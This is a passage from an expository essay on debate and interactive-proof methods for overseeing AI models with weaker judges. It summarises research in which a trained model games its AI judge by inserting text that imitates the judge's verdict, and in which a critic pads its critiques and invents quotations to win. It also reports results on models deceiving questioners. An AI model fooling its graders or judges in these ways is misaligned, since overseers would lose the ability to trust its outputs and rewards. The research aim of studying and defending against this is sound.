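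The researchers also let panels of AI judges discuss the case after hearing the debate. They instructed some judges to start from a true general belief and others from a false one. In panels of seven judges based on the same model, judges in a minority with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those in a minority with the wrong answer. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% for the right answer and 27.8% for the wrong one. This supports the worry about shared blind spots, although the copies here were judges, not debaters.

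Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with a form of open consultancy, in which the first model defended its own solution without a critic. Debate helped in three of the five model pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

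Debate succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing mistakes and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing mistakes, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but these conditions make sense.

A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. The critic was also free to agree with the solution, so it was more like an independent expert reviewing a party's report than an opposing lawyer. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to debate may therefore come from independent review, which an inquisitorial system can also provide.

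### Training a model to win debates

These experiments mostly used existing models instructed to debate, whereas the original proposal was to train models by rewarding the winner. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used mathematics problems so that they could check the models' answers against correct answers that the judge could not see.

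In the ordinary version, a model solved problems and received a reward when a weaker AI judge accepted its solutions. It soon learned to exploit the judge, for instance by inserting comments that imitated the judge's verdict. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and in that role it received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the ordinary version and 77.3% for a model trained using the correct answers.

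However, two copies of one model were not automatically equal opponents, because the judge's weaknesses could favor one role. In early trials, the judge preferred longer critiques, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations.

The experiment also bears on whether a neutral examiner is possible. In one version, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and object only to important flaws. By the end of training, it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic told to attack. The reward for winning had overridden the instruction to be fair, which supports Michael and colleagues' view that neutrality has to come from the incentives.

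But when the researchers used the known answers to reward the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to classify them accurately. Developers can therefore train something like a neutral examiner for problems whose answers they can check. Training the critic to convince the judge of the truth was much harder, so a judge might not believe even an honest examiner.

### Questioning as an interactive proof

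Cryptographers and complexity theorists have long studied how to question a single untrusted source. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier asks questions likely to expose it if it is false. Irving and colleagues argued that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE, a broad class that includes working out who wins many board games. A judge who only checks one written argument can settle questions in NP, a class that most experts believe is much smaller. But Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a verifier who asks one prover random questions can also settle anything in PSPACE, so in theory the judge does not always need a second advocate.

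*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this idea to a person questioning an AI model. In its example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before hearing the model's explanation, the organizer lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. She then picks requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the claim if any check fails.

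Suppose a false claim passes a properly executed check with probability at most *q*, and the person carries out each check properly with probability at least *c*. The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

If *q* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.95, this is 0.525, and a false claim survives five checks at most 4% of the time, however cleverly the model answers. But the person is only sure to accept a true claim if they judge all five checks correctly, and the chance of that may be as low as 77%, even if the model always answers well. Adding checks catches more false claims but also makes it more likely that an honest model will fail because of the questioner's mistakes.

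The method requires the questioner to keep the claim fixed, know what would make it false, and have reliable records to check it against. Her questions must also have a known chance of exposing a false claim. Follow-up questions that don't can still guide her, but they do not count as evidence. If the schedule has 100 requirements and only one conflict, she would need to make 299 random checks to reduce the risk of accepting it to 5%, so she would do better to check each requirement once.

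Courts could use random checks for some claims. If one in ten of a company's invoices is false, 29 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false invoice. A single witness's account of a fight doesn't provide a similar set of items to sample. Still, a good test sometimes turns up by chance, as it did at Outreau when Badaoui confirmed an invented murder. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's rule would have required Burgaud to reject that claim immediately, but it would not have determined how he should treat her other accusations.

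Ordinary questioning without these safeguards gave uneven results in simulations where one AI model questioned another. On 198 difficult science questions, models instructed to defend a wrong answer fooled the questioner in 6% to 9% of cases. On 513 harder questions, with no instruction to deceive, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers and only 25% of its right ones. A stronger pair did better, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 73% of GPT-5.5's right answers and 37% of its wrong ones.
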